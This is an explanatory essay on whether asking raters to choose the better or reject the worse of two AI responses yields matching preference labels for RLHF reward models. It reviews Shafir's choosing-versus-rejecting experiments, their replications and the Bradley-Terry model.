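# Choosing versus rejecting: whether asking for the better or the worse of two AI responses gives matching preference labels

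## What is being asked when raters pick the better or the worse of two responses?

A person facing two options can be asked which one to take or which one to give up, and either answer settles the decision. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that the two questions can lead to different decisions. People both chose and rejected an option with strong good and bad features relatively more often than a plainer one. This matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers train new models on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. These judgments come from paid raters or other language models. Some are collected by asking which response is worse, and the usual training method treats both kinds of answer as the same information.

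*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes a pair of responses that shows how problems could arise. A user wants to understand how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests a Google search. In the other, it fluently explains the Electoral College, including the statewide tallies and the winner-takes-all rule in 48 states, but gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number a candidate needs as 250. The real figures are 538 and 270. Bai and colleagues count the apology as the better response because it is honest, though they concede that it is unhelpful.

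A sensible rater could prefer either response. When asked for the better one, a rater may think of everything the long answer explains, and when asked for the worse one, may think of its false numbers. The long answer would then be picked as both the better and the worse response. This is only a conjecture about this pair, which Bai and colleagues used to test models rather than raters.

### From a click to a score

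Raters in Bai and colleagues' project chatted with a model through a web page. At each of the model's turns, they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it on an eight-step scale with no midpoint, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest marks and gave all the others equal weight, however strong the preference.

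That trace is a preference label, a record that one response to a prompt beat another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, writes it as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Many datasets call the two responses "chosen" and "rejected", and both names are slightly misleading. As Lambert points out, every response on offer may be wrong, so the chosen one may only be less wrong than the rest. The rater may also never have picked out the rejected response as worse. A rater asked for the better response picks only that one, and the other is labelled "rejected" because it is left over. A rater asked for the worse response picks that one instead, and whoever prepared the data labels the other "chosen".

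A preference label only ranks two responses. To train on such labels, developers first fit a reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, so that the preferred response in each pair scores higher than the other. They then train the assistant to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, p, and makes the probability that A beats B equal to p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, a line of algebra turns this into

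P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For this gap of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should prefer A. A gap of 3 would give 0.95 and a gap of zero 0.50. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing because, as Lambert notes, only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which here is 0.31 if the record lists A as the winner and 1.31 if it lists B. The formula can work well in practice. Bai and colleagues compared such probabilities with labels and found that reward models trained only on their helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated.

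The model uses only a prompt, two responses and a record of which one won. It has no term for the question the rater read. "B is worse" is recorded as "A is better", so the model gives both answers the same probability, 0.73.

A reward model reads the prompt, so it can in principle learn to adjust for whether a question is framed positively or negatively. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words, and a negative prompt reversed this pattern. Reward models never receive the rater's instructions, however, so they cannot adjust for them, and any influence the instructions had ends up in the score. Lambert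 points out in a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with whatever the framing of the comparison nudged raters toward.

### When the two answers match

A choosing question asks which of two options to take or which is better, and a rejecting question asks which to give up or which is worse. The two questions give matching labels if the response people do not reject is the one they would have chosen. Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, treats the two tasks as logically interchangeable, since anyone who prefers the first option will reject the second.

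Shafir asked half of the respondents which option they would choose and the other half which they would reject. He used separate groups because a person who has just called one response better is unlikely to then call it worse, even if they would have done so had that question come first. With separate groups, the natural measure is the choose-plus-reject sum, which is the percentage of one group who choose an option plus the percentage of the other group who reject it. For two options, the sum is 100 if the answers are complementary. Here is an invented result for the election pair.

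| Response | Chose it as better | Rejected it as worse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with false figures | 60% | 52% | 112 |
| Short apology | 40% | 48% | 88 |

The two sums always add up to 200, so the second row adds no information. Labels from the first group favour the long answer by 60 to 40, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a score gap of about 0.41. Raters in the second group keep the long answer only 48 times in 100, which makes the gap −0.08. The reward model would therefore learn opposite rankings of the same two responses, depending on which group's labels it was trained on.

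With 100 raters in each group, the standard error of the sum is about 7 points, so a single sum of 112 would be weak evidence. A sum of 100 does not prove that raters judged sensibly, because raters who flipped coins would choose each response half the time and reject it half the time, which also gives 100. If the interface allows ties and a fifth of each group uses them, complementary answers add up to 80. An even-numbered scale like the one in Bai and colleagues' project removes that problem by forcing a direction. The logic holds only for pairs, because with three responses, one can be neither the best nor the worst.

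Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic set out the principle behind complementarity before Shafir's experiments, in a 1988 paper that Cambridge University Press later put online as a book chapter, *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012). They call it procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same order of preference. They compare it to finding the heavier of two objects on a pan balance. Watching for the side that goes down or the side that goes up gives the same answer, because each object already has a weight before anyone weighs it.

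Preferences may not be like that. Shafir describes a well-known failure of the principle in which people choose a lottery with a better chance of winning over one with a bigger prize, then put a higher price on the one they didn't choose. The pattern has appeared in numerous experiments, including one with professional gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. A mismatch between picking the better response and picking the worse one would be more surprising, because those two tasks seem much more alike than choosing and pricing.

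RLHF makes the same assumption. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe it as the assumption that each rater has a preference about the response and that the task captures it. They count consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign of a genuine preference, and they argue that raters often construct an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind when the material is ambiguous or value-laden. They accept that this is probably not a problem for many comparisons, because one response is clearly better.

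On their account, inconsistency alone does not make labels useless. A rater who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and it can be reasonable to train on it. This reasoning does not hold when the answers vary with something the model should not learn, such as surface wording. A gap between choosing and rejecting would be this kind of variation.

### Reversing the question and changing the criterion

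Procedure invariance applies only to equivalent questions, and discussions of AI feedback easily confuse two kinds of rewording. One reverses the question but keeps the criterion, as when "better" becomes "worse" or "more harmful" becomes "less harmful". The other changes the criterion, as when "more helpful" becomes "less harmful". These last two phrases ask different questions, though they can seem equivalent because both point toward the good response. Only a reversal logically requires opposite answers.

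A rater can think, without contradiction, that the long answer about elections is both the more helpful of the two, because it explains a lot, and the more harmful, because it could misinform a voter.

| Question | Rater's pick | Winner in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | Long answer | Long answer |
| Which is less helpful? | Short apology | Long answer |
| Which is more harmful? | Long answer | Short apology |
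| Which is less harmful? | Short apology | Short apology |

The first two rows necessarily have the same winner, and so do the last two. The winner changes between the two pairs, which is not irrational. This rater picked the long answer as both "more helpful" and "more harmful", which resembles Shafir's result but has a simpler explanation, since helpfulness and harmfulness are different qualities.

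Bai and colleagues' data come from two tasks that differ in both the criterion and the direction of the choice. Raters on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Raters on the other task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The part of the data behind most of the published results holds about 96,000 comparisons of the first kind and 44,000 of the second, so nearly a third of the labels began as a choice of the worse response. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, ranking well over half the pairs the wrong way round. This makes sense if a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful. However, the two tasks also used different prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the question. To measure that effect, raters would have to judge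 the same pairs on the same criterion with only the direction changed.

Reversing the question can also change more than the label, as it did in the red-teaming task. The conversation continued from whichever response the rater clicked, so helpfulness chats tended to improve as they went on and red-teaming chats tended to get worse. Even if raters had always picked opposite responses under the two questions, they would have seen different pairs later in the conversation. A red-teamer who clicks the more harmful response also takes the one they judge worse, because the chat continues from it, whereas Shafir's respondents gave up the option they rejected.

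Asking for the worse response instead of the better one can change the criterion as well as reverse the question, because "better" names no criterion. "Helpful" is not much more specific. Bai and colleagues mostly left raters to interpret it, and Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A single rater might also switch between interpretations, taking "which is better?" to be about how much each response explains and "which is worse?" to be about mistakes. If the longer response explains more but also contains more mistakes, the rater could pick it both times. The dataset would then list it once as the winner and once as the loser, even though both answers may be sensible. Narrower questions, such as which response has more factual errors and which has fewer, make such a change of criterion much less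 likely.

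## What did the original choosing-versus-rejecting experiments find?

Shafir predicted the mismatch before finding it. His article *Choosing versus rejecting*, in *Memory & Cognition*, starts from an earlier proposal by Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, that a feature weighs more when it matches the kind of answer people have to give. For instance, a prize in dollars should matter more to someone naming a price in dollars than to someone who only has to pick a lottery. This would help explain why people put a higher price on a lottery they didn't choose.

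Shafir applied the same idea to choosing and rejecting. People need a reason to choose an option, which its good features supply, or a reason to reject it, which its bad features supply. Good features should therefore weigh more when people choose and bad features more when they reject, a hypothesis called compatibility.

To test the compatibility hypothesis, researchers need a pair in which one option, called enriched, has more good features and more bad features than the other, called impoverished, which has few striking features of either kind. If the hypothesis is right, people asked which option to choose should give more weight to the enriched option's good features, and people asked which to reject should give more weight to its bad ones. The percentage who choose the enriched option and the percentage who reject it should then add up to more than 100.

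The participants were Princeton undergraduates, who filled out paper booklets. Each answered two or three of Shafir's problems, separated by unrelated filler questions, and saw only the choosing or the rejecting version of each problem. Shafir varied the order of the options so that position would not favor either one. He also checked the enriched options with 26 other subjects, at least 85% of whom said that the enriched option had more reasons both for and against it.

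### The custody case

In the best-known problem, participants imagined serving on a jury that had to give one parent sole custody of an only child after a messy divorce. They based their decision on five facts about each parent. One group said which parent they would award custody to, and the other said which parent they would deny it to.

| | Parent A (impoverished) | Parent B (enriched) | How pilot subjects saw Parent B's feature |
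|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Average | Above average | Highly positive |
| Bond with the child | Reasonable rapport | Very close | Highly positive |
| Social life | Relatively stable | Extremely active | Close to neutral |
| Work | Average hours | Lots of travel | Negative |
| Health | Average | Minor problems | Negative |

The last column comes from Shafir and Cheek's *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (2024). They also report that pilot subjects rated all five of Parent A's features as neutral. Those ratings were on paper and no longer exist, so nobody can check how strong each feature seemed to students at the time.

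Among the 170 participants, Parent B was awarded custody by 64% of the choosing group and denied it by 55% of the rejecting group. These percentages sum to 119 rather than 100 because only 45% of the rejecting group left Parent B with custody, 19 points fewer than in the choosing group. The gap has a z of 2.48, or about two and a half times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 75 experiments.

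The experiment gives firm evidence that the two groups differed, but only a rough estimate of how much. With about 85 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 4 to 34 percentage points. It is also uncertain whether most students would deny custody to Parent B, since 55% of 85 people is well within the range that chance could produce if students were evenly split.

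### The other seven problems

The vacation problem has the same structure. Spot A is average in nearly every respect, including its weather, beaches and nightlife. Spot B has lots of sunshine, gorgeous beaches with coral reefs and an ultra-modern hotel, but also very cold water, very strong winds and no nightlife. In the choosing group, 67% of people preferred Spot B, while 48% of the rejecting group cancelled it.

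*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) collects the figures for all eight problems. In the table, "rejected" refers to whichever form of giving up an option each problem used.

| Problem | Participants | Chose the enriched option | Rejected the enriched option | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parent for custody | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119 |
| 2. Vacation spot | 172 | 67% | 48% | 115 |
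| 3. College course | 424 | 75% | 35% | 110 |
| 4. Two lotteries, larger prizes | 279 | 75% | 50% | 125 |
| 5. Two lotteries, smaller prizes | 278 | 77% | 40% | 117 |
| 6. Ice cream flavour | 359 | 72% | 45% | 117 |
| 7. Candidate for town council president | 398 | 21% | 92% | 113 |
| 8. Three lotteries | 139 | 61% | 56% | 117 |

All eight sums exceed 100, and they average about 117. Chandrashekar and colleagues pool the differences between the two groups into a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.38, between what psychologists usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

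The evidence is stronger for some problems than for others. If the two groups were equal in size throughout, the test that gave 2.48 for custody gives about 2.0 for the vacation and for the three lotteries, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, and 4.3 for the first pair of lotteries. If the true effects were exactly as large as the observed ones, eight independent experiments of these sizes would all pass the threshold only about 9% of the time. It is therefore slightly suspicious that all eight passed. Luck may have enlarged some of the effects, or weaker problems may have gone unreported, but the result isn't rare enough to show either.

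In all eight of Shafir's problems, people chose and rejected the enriched option *relatively* more often, as the article's abstract claims. The subtitle, "Why some options are both better and worse than others", is easy to read as the stronger claim that a majority chose the enriched option and a majority also rejected it. That happened only in the custody case and the three-lottery problem. In five of the other problems, a majority vote would have picked the same winner under either question, and in the remaining one the rejecting group split evenly. If these were preference labels, switching the question would usually have changed the winner's margin without changing the winner.

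The three-lottery problem needed a different procedure, because rejecting one of three options still leaves two. Shafir therefore had the rejecting group give up two lotteries, one at a time, and treated the remaining one as their choice. If choosing and rejecting were complementary, the percentage who chose a lottery and the percentage who rejected it would again add up to 100. The enriched lottery offered an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $20. The two impoverished lotteries offered a 50% and a 60% chance of a much smaller prize, with nothing to lose. In the choosing group, 61% picked the enriched lottery, but only 44% of the rejecting group kept it. The effect therefore isn't limited to problems with two options.

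None of the rejecting questions asked which option was worse. Participants denied custody, cancelled a vacation, postponed a course, gave up a lottery or a flavour, or decided whom not to vote for. Some of these actions bring in other considerations. For example, cancelling or giving up an option suggests that the person already has it. Postponing a course differs most from judging it worse, because the student must eventually take both courses and decides only which comes first. Course Y has an extremely interesting reading list and a professor with a very good reputation, but it is tough, sometimes slow-going and meets for more hours a week than usual. A student may think Course Y is better but postpone it to have a lighter semester. The choosing and rejecting questions still lead to the same two outcomes, so the comparison is a fair test of decisions, but it is less direct evidence about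 raters who judge which of two texts is worse and give nothing up.

### One weight for choosing and another for rejecting

Shafir describes compatibility with a simple model. An option's value is the total of its good features plus a weight times the total of its bad ones, which count as negative. The weight is larger when people reject than when they choose. If g is the total of the good features and b is the size of the bad ones, then

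value when choosing = g − c × b

value when rejecting = g − r × b, with r larger than c

People choose the option with the higher value under the first formula and reject the option with the lower value under the second. Each question needs only one weight, because only the relative importance of good and bad features affects the decision. Doubling the importance of good features has the same effect on the ranking as halving the importance of bad ones.

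In a hypothetical example, an enriched option has 8 points of good features and 5 of bad, and an impoverished option has 2 of good and 1 of bad. Bad features have a weight of 1 when choosing and 2 when rejecting.

| | Enriched option | Impoverished option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing (weight 1) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Choose the enriched option |
| Rejecting (weight 2) | 8 − 10 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | Reject the enriched option |

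The same person, with the same opinion of every feature, picks the enriched option both times. The general condition follows from comparing the two values. The enriched option has 6 more points of good and 4 more of bad, a ratio of 1.5. People choose it if this ratio is above c and reject it if the ratio is below r. Both happen when

c < (extra good ÷ extra bad) < r

The ratio here, 1.5, lies between 1 and 2. The enriched option would win under both questions if the ratio were 3, and lose under both if it were 0.5. If one option has more good features than the other and no more bad ones, it wins whatever the weights, so the wording of the question cannot change the result.

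The condition also helps interpret the choose-plus-reject sum. The ratio will differ from person to person, because one juror cares a great deal about travel and another hardly at all. If they all share the same two weights, the amount by which the sum exceeds 100 is the percentage of people whose ratio falls between those weights. So even on Shafir's account, about four in five participants in the custody case would have been consistent, with 45% favouring Parent B under either question and 36% favouring Parent A. The other 19% would have given answers that depended on the question.

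The experiment can't confirm this division, because nobody answered both questions. If we don't assume the model is right, some people might award custody to Parent A and also deny it to Parent A if asked both questions. The observed 19 points is the share who would do this for Parent B minus the share who would do it for Parent A, so the total share of people who would switch could be larger.

Shafir acknowledges that compatibility has no formal definition, so no rule determines in advance which features match which response. The natural assumption is that good features match choosing and bad features match rejecting, but someone still has to judge which features are good. Jurors might disagree, for example, about whether an extremely active social life counts for or against a parent. The model also doesn't specify how much extra weight a match adds, so it predicts the direction of the effect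 but not its size.

His second limit is that the effects should be mild when one option is clearly superior. The model predicts this because few people fall in between when the ratio is far above or far below both weights.

The lotteries are hard to reconcile with that limit. In Problem 4, the impoverished lottery offers a 50% chance of $50, worth $25 on average. The enriched one offers an 80% chance of $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10, worth $118 on average. The enriched lottery's average payoff is clearly better, yet half of the rejecting group gave it up, and the problem has the largest sum of the eight. In Problem 5, the impoverished lottery offers a 20% chance of $50, worth $10 on average, while the enriched one offers a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of losing $5, worth $58 on average. Yet 40% of the rejecting group gave up the enriched lottery.

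If the good and bad features in Problem 4 are simply the average winnings and losses, the enriched lottery has $95 of extra good for $2 of extra bad. People would have to weigh a dollar of loss more than 47.5 times as heavily as a dollar of gain before giving it up, which is hard to believe. A defender of compatibility can answer that people don't calculate like this, and that "you could lose money" is a single striking reason against a lottery, however small the loss. But guessing would also produce a 50–50 split, and the money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by answering carelessly. The article's largest sum of choosing and rejecting percentages may therefore partly reflect confusion over which lottery to give up, as well as the weight of bad features.

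### An unpopular candidate

In Problem 7, which has the strangest numbers in the table, participants were to vote for the president of their town council using information from a friend who knew local politics. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues reprint the descriptions in *Supplementary Materials for Accentuation and compatibility*. Candidate A is a local businessman who enjoys camping, majored in history, has two children at the local elementary school and was once voted "Most Enthusiastic" in high school. Candidate B served honourably as the council's vice president and organised a fundraiser for the local children's hospital. B was also voted "Best Looking" in high school, has bragged about being promiscuous and has repeatedly refused to disclose income tax records.

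Candidate B, the enriched option, did badly under both questions. In the choosing group, 21% voted for B, and in the rejecting group, 92% voted against B. These percentages still add up to 113, whereas complementary answers would add up to 100, with 79% rejecting B. If the 398 participants were split evenly, about 42 people in the choosing group voted for B, and about 16 in the rejecting group did not reject B.

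The sums of 113 for Candidate B and 125 for the lotteries are hard to compare directly. Only 21% chose Candidate B, so that sum could not have exceeded 121 even if everyone in the other group had rejected B. The odds give a fairer comparison. The odds in favour of Candidate B were about three times as high under the choosing question as under the rejecting one, and the same was true of the enriched lottery in Problem 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so labels from the choosing and rejecting groups would give score gaps that differ by about 1.1 in both problems.

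Problem 7 also matters because the results of the other seven have a simpler possible explanation. In each of them, the enriched option was the more popular one when the two groups' results are averaged, and its lead was larger under the choosing question. That could happen without any special link between good features and choosing if any difference between the options counted for more when choosing, a hypothesis known as accentuation. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, argues that Shafir's problems cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because the enriched option was the more attractive one in every task. Ganzach writes that a proper test needs an enriched option that is *less* attractive than its rival.

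Problem 7 meets that description. Ganzach's article follows earlier work in measuring attractiveness as the average preference across the two tasks, which gives Candidate B 14.5% (21% chose B and 8% did not reject B). Accentuation implies that Candidate A, the favourite, should have had the larger lead in the choosing group, but A led by 79 to 21 there and by 92 to 8 in the rejecting group. Compatibility predicts this result, because Candidate B's scandals should weigh more heavily with people deciding whom to reject.

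Shafir's original data therefore favour compatibility over accentuation only because of this one problem, which is among those that gave the opposite result in a later rerun.

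## Do the original results replicate?

The first published attempt to replicate any of Shafir's problems came out in 2018, 25 years after his article. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues tried to replicate 28 psychology findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved each procedure before anyone collected data. Shafir's finding was not among the 15 that replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance.

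### The custody case in many countries

Klein and colleagues used only the custody case, which 7,901 people answered. As in 1993, one group awarded custody and the other denied it.

| | Awarded custody | Denied custody | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A (impoverished) | 54.5% | 52.4% | 107 |
| Parent B (enriched) | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93 |

Compatibility predicts a sum above 100 for Parent B, but the sum was below 100. Klein and colleagues report a standardised effect of −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.09), compared with the 0.35 they calculate for the original study.

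These answers are evidence against compatibility, but they aren't complementary either. The sum of 93 is well short of 100, given a standard error of only about 1.1 points with this many people. As in 1993, the winner of a majority vote depended on the question, but this time both majorities picked the plain option, Parent A. Most people in one group awarded custody to Parent A, and most people in the other denied it to Parent A.

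The result varied little from place to place. About 19% of the samples showed a significant effect in the opposite direction to Shafir's, 2% showed one in his direction, and the rest showed no significant effect. Klein and colleagues found no significant difference between lab and online samples, or between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and samples from elsewhere.

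Shafir raised three objections in a commentary the same year, which Chandrashekar and colleagues summarise. Klein and colleagues had tested one of the eight problems. They had listed the parents in the same order for everyone, whereas he had varied the order. The parents' features might also have changed in meaning since he wrote them.

The objection about order is serious. If Parent A always came first, as one would guess from the letters, and some people tend to pick whatever comes first, Parent A's share would rise under both questions and Parent B's would fall by the same amount. A shift of 3.5 percentage points in each group would lower Parent B's sum from 100 to 93. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain the reversal without any difference in how people choose and reject.

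The objection about meaning is harder to judge. If the result depends heavily on how people see work travel or an active social life, we might expect it to differ between countries, and it didn't noticeably. However, many of the samples were small, and attitudes may have shifted in the same direction in most places.

Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, quote a passage from Shafir's reply that makes this objection more plausible. Shafir says he first created enriched options that people preferred when choosing, then added bad features so that people would reject them too. Options balanced this way for Princeton undergraduates could easily be unbalanced for anyone else.

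### All eight problems again

Chandrashekar and colleagues planned their own replication before they knew about the Many Labs result. It happens to answer two of Shafir's objections, because they reran all eight problems and varied the order of the options. They also preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Their 1,026 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This was close to their target of 1,092, which would have given them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the smallest one in the original article.

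The table gives their results for the enriched option beside the sums from 1993. The effect size, Cohen's d, is positive if people favoured the enriched option more when choosing than when rejecting, as Shafir found.

| Problem | Sum in 1993 | Chose it in the rerun | Rejected it in the rerun | Sum in the rerun | Effect size in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parent for custody | 119 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8 | 0.03 |
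| 2. Vacation spot | 115 | 44.4% | 51.4% | 95.8 | −0.09 |
| 3. College course | 110 | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95.1 | −0.10 |
| 4. Two lotteries, larger prizes | 125 | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113.0 | 0.30 |
| 5. Two lotteries, smaller prizes | 117 | 85.2% | 33.4% | 118.6 | 0.45 |
| 6. Ice cream flavour | 117 | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103.3 | 0.07 |
| 7. Candidate for town council president | 113 | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80.2 | −0.52 |
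| 8. Three lotteries | 117 | 68.1% | 21.8% | 89.9 | −0.22 |

Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that problems 4 and 5 gave results similar to the original, problems 7 and 8 gave opposite results, and the other four showed no effect. Their overall effect size is −0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.03. For the original article, they calculate 0.38 on the same measure and 0.32 on a second measure, which tests whether the enriched option received more than half of all the picks.

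The four null results are informative because the sample was large. For the custody case, the interval around the effect size runs from −0.09 to 0.16, well below the original estimate of 0.39. In an analysis they added after preregistering, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the custody data were 7.7 times as likely under no effect as under an effect in Shafir's direction. For the vacation and the college course, the ratio was about 30.

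Chandrashekar and colleagues' custody sum was 101.8, which also differs from the 93 in Klein and colleagues' earlier rerun. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Only Chandrashekar and colleagues varied the order of the parents, which fits the suspicion about order, but the two studies also had different participants.

Problem 7 produced a real and large reversal. In 1993, the odds in favour of Candidate B were about three times as high under the choosing question as under the rejecting one. In the rerun, they were about a quarter as high. This was the only problem in the original article that favoured compatibility over accentuation, so its failure to replicate weakens Shafir's explanation more than the failure of any other problem would.

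The other reversal, in the three-lottery problem, probably comes from how Chandrashekar and colleagues counted. Each person in the rejecting group gave up two of the three lotteries, so the percentages of people who gave up each lottery should add up to 200. The published figures, 41.3%, 36.9% and 21.8%, add up to 100, so they must be shares of all rejections rather than of people.

The published test fits this reading. Counting every rejection separately gives about 1,539 picks, of which the enriched lottery received about 37%. Comparing that share with 50% gives almost exactly the z of −10.00 that Chandrashekar and colleagues report. But with three options, the benchmark should be a third. One person who chooses and one who rejects make three picks between them, and if their answers are complementary, the enriched lottery gets one of the three on average. The observed 37% is above that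 benchmark.

Shafir counted people instead. By his method, 43.6% of the rejecting group (twice 21.8%) gave up the enriched lottery. Adding the 68.1% who chose it gives about 112, close to his 117, and with roughly 513 people in each group, the excess over 100 is nearly four standard errors. Chandrashekar and colleagues do not report this sum. It is inferred from the published percentages and assumes that nobody gave up the same lottery twice. If the inference is right, three problems matched the original and one reversed. The average effect size would rise only to about 0.05, so their general conclusion would stand.

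It would also make the pattern in the results clearer, because the three problems that replicated would be the three lottery problems, whose options contain only probabilities and dollar amounts. The five that failed to replicate all describe people, places, courses or ice cream in words.

In four of those five (all except the candidates), the share who chose the enriched option fell by between 10 and 23 points compared with 1993, while the share who rejected it moved by less than 8. If the enriched options had simply become less popular, rejections would have risen by about as much as choices fell, and the sums would have stayed about the same. A drop in choices without a matching rise in rejections could happen if the plain options now had some attractions of their own.

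Differences in procedure might also have played a part. Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants answered all eight problems in a row, while Shafir's answered two or three, separated by filler questions. Chandrashekar and colleagues' participants also rated how good or bad both options were after each problem, which may have made them pay more attention to good features when they next had to reject an option. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same people showed a strong effect in the two-lottery problems.

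The rerun is also better evidence than the 1993 data of how often the wording changes the outcome. In all seven two-option problems, a majority vote gave the same winner under both questions.

### A new Parent A

Shafir and Cheek tested the objection about meaning directly. In 2022, they asked MTurk workers to rate how good or bad it is for a parent to have various features, from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). The table shows how 172 people rated the original ten features.

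| Parent A | Rating | Parent B | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 1.24 | Above-average income | 2.78 |
| Average health | 1.74 | Minor health problems | −0.19 |
| Average working hours | 2.03 | Lots of work-related travel | −1.85 |
| Reasonable rapport with the child | 2.42 | Very close relationship with the child | 4.24 |
| Relatively stable social life | 2.62 | Extremely active social life | −0.44 |

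Parent A was supposed to be neutral, but all five of its features now look good. They add up to about 10 points of good and none of bad, compared with 7 good and 2.5 bad for Parent B. Under Shafir's model, people prefer an option with more good and less bad whatever the weights, so the wording of the question shouldn't matter. This sum is crude, and it wrongly predicts that people will clearly favor Parent A, perhaps because a very close bond with the child outweighs several mild advantages. But Parent B no longer has more good features than Parent A, so the two no longer fit the definition of an enriched and an impoverished option.

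Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions. In the first, they replaced almost all of the parents' traits. Parent A now has no college degree, tells jokes badly, sometimes has to travel, sleeps poorly now and then, and avoids a few foods. Parent B has a fairly close relationship with the child, an above-average income and light working hours, but has a couple of drinks almost every night and is not very strict about following household rules.

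In the second version, they kept Parent B exactly as in 1993 and made Parent A less appealing. They left Parent A's average income and average health unchanged, but replaced the working hours, the rapport and the stable social life with occasional travel, a relaxed attitude to household rules and an occasional drink with friends. By the same crude addition, Parent A falls from about 10 points to between 2 and 3, compared with 4.5 for Parent B.

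They preregistered both experiments and recruited 600 people for each through Prolific, another online platform. After excluding people who failed an attention check or did not confirm that they had answered seriously, they still had more than three times as many participants as the original. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Version of the custody case | Participants | Awarded to Parent B | Denied to Parent B | Sum |
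|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119 |
| Original text, Klein and colleagues | 7,901 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93 |
| Original text, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 102 |
| Both parents rewritten, Shafir and Cheek | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128 |
| Only Parent A rewritten, Shafir and Cheek | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119 |

Both new sums are far above 100 (z = 6.64 and 4.40). In both versions, most participants asked which parent should be awarded custody chose Parent B, as did most participants asked which parent should be denied it.

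The second version is more persuasive because it changed so little. Parent B has the same five features as in the reruns of the original text, where the effect was absent or reversed, but the effect returned when Shafir and Cheek made Parent A duller. A cleaner experiment would have shown some of the Prolific participants the old Parent A at the same time, to rule out that the participants, rather than the features, made the difference. Shafir and Cheek mention that they ran the original problem themselves in 2021 and also failed to get the 1993 result, so both sides agree that the old wording no longer produces it.

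These experiments reproduce Shafir's pattern but can't confirm his explanation of it, because accentuation also predicts a sum above 100 when the enriched option is more popular. Averaged over the two questions, the enriched parent was more popular in both versions.

### Did the features change?

Shafir and Cheek attribute the failures to three decades of social change. Average working hours may sound better when many people want to work less, and an average income may sound better when more families are struggling. They report that people saw frequent work travel as highly negative in the late 1980s, as neutral in 2017 and as negative again in 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic. The pandemic explanation has little support in their second survey, in which 164 people rated work travel separately for COVID times (average −2.31) and for other times (average −1.99).

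Chandrashekar and Feldman ask, "Changed how and from what?" The original ratings are lost, so the claim that Parent A once seemed neutral rests on Shafir and Cheek's account. Perhaps average health always seemed mildly good to people. The only check in the 1993 article was whether the enriched option had more reasons for and against it, not how good the plain option seemed.

Even if the ratings changed, time may not be the reason. Shafir's participants were undergraduates, whereas the people who rated the features in 2022 were 38 years old on average, and many were presumably parents. They may value a stable social life and ordinary working hours more than students do in any decade. Giving the original problem to undergraduates at the same university today would help to separate the two explanations. Which one is right matters little for Shafir's theory, because under either one the later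 participants were in effect judging a different pair of options.

### Old materials or new ones

The two sides also disagree about what a rerun with the original materials can show. Shafir and Cheek argue that it can mislead. Some findings, such as optical illusions, should last for a very long time, but others depend on attitudes that can change within a few years. Their example is a 1990s experiment that relied on Americans knowing more about Ronald Reagan than about John Major, then recently Britain's prime minister. Anyone repeating it today would need new names. In their view, replicators who reuse old materials can conclude only that those materials no longer produce the same pattern, which they consider "of limited insight by itself".

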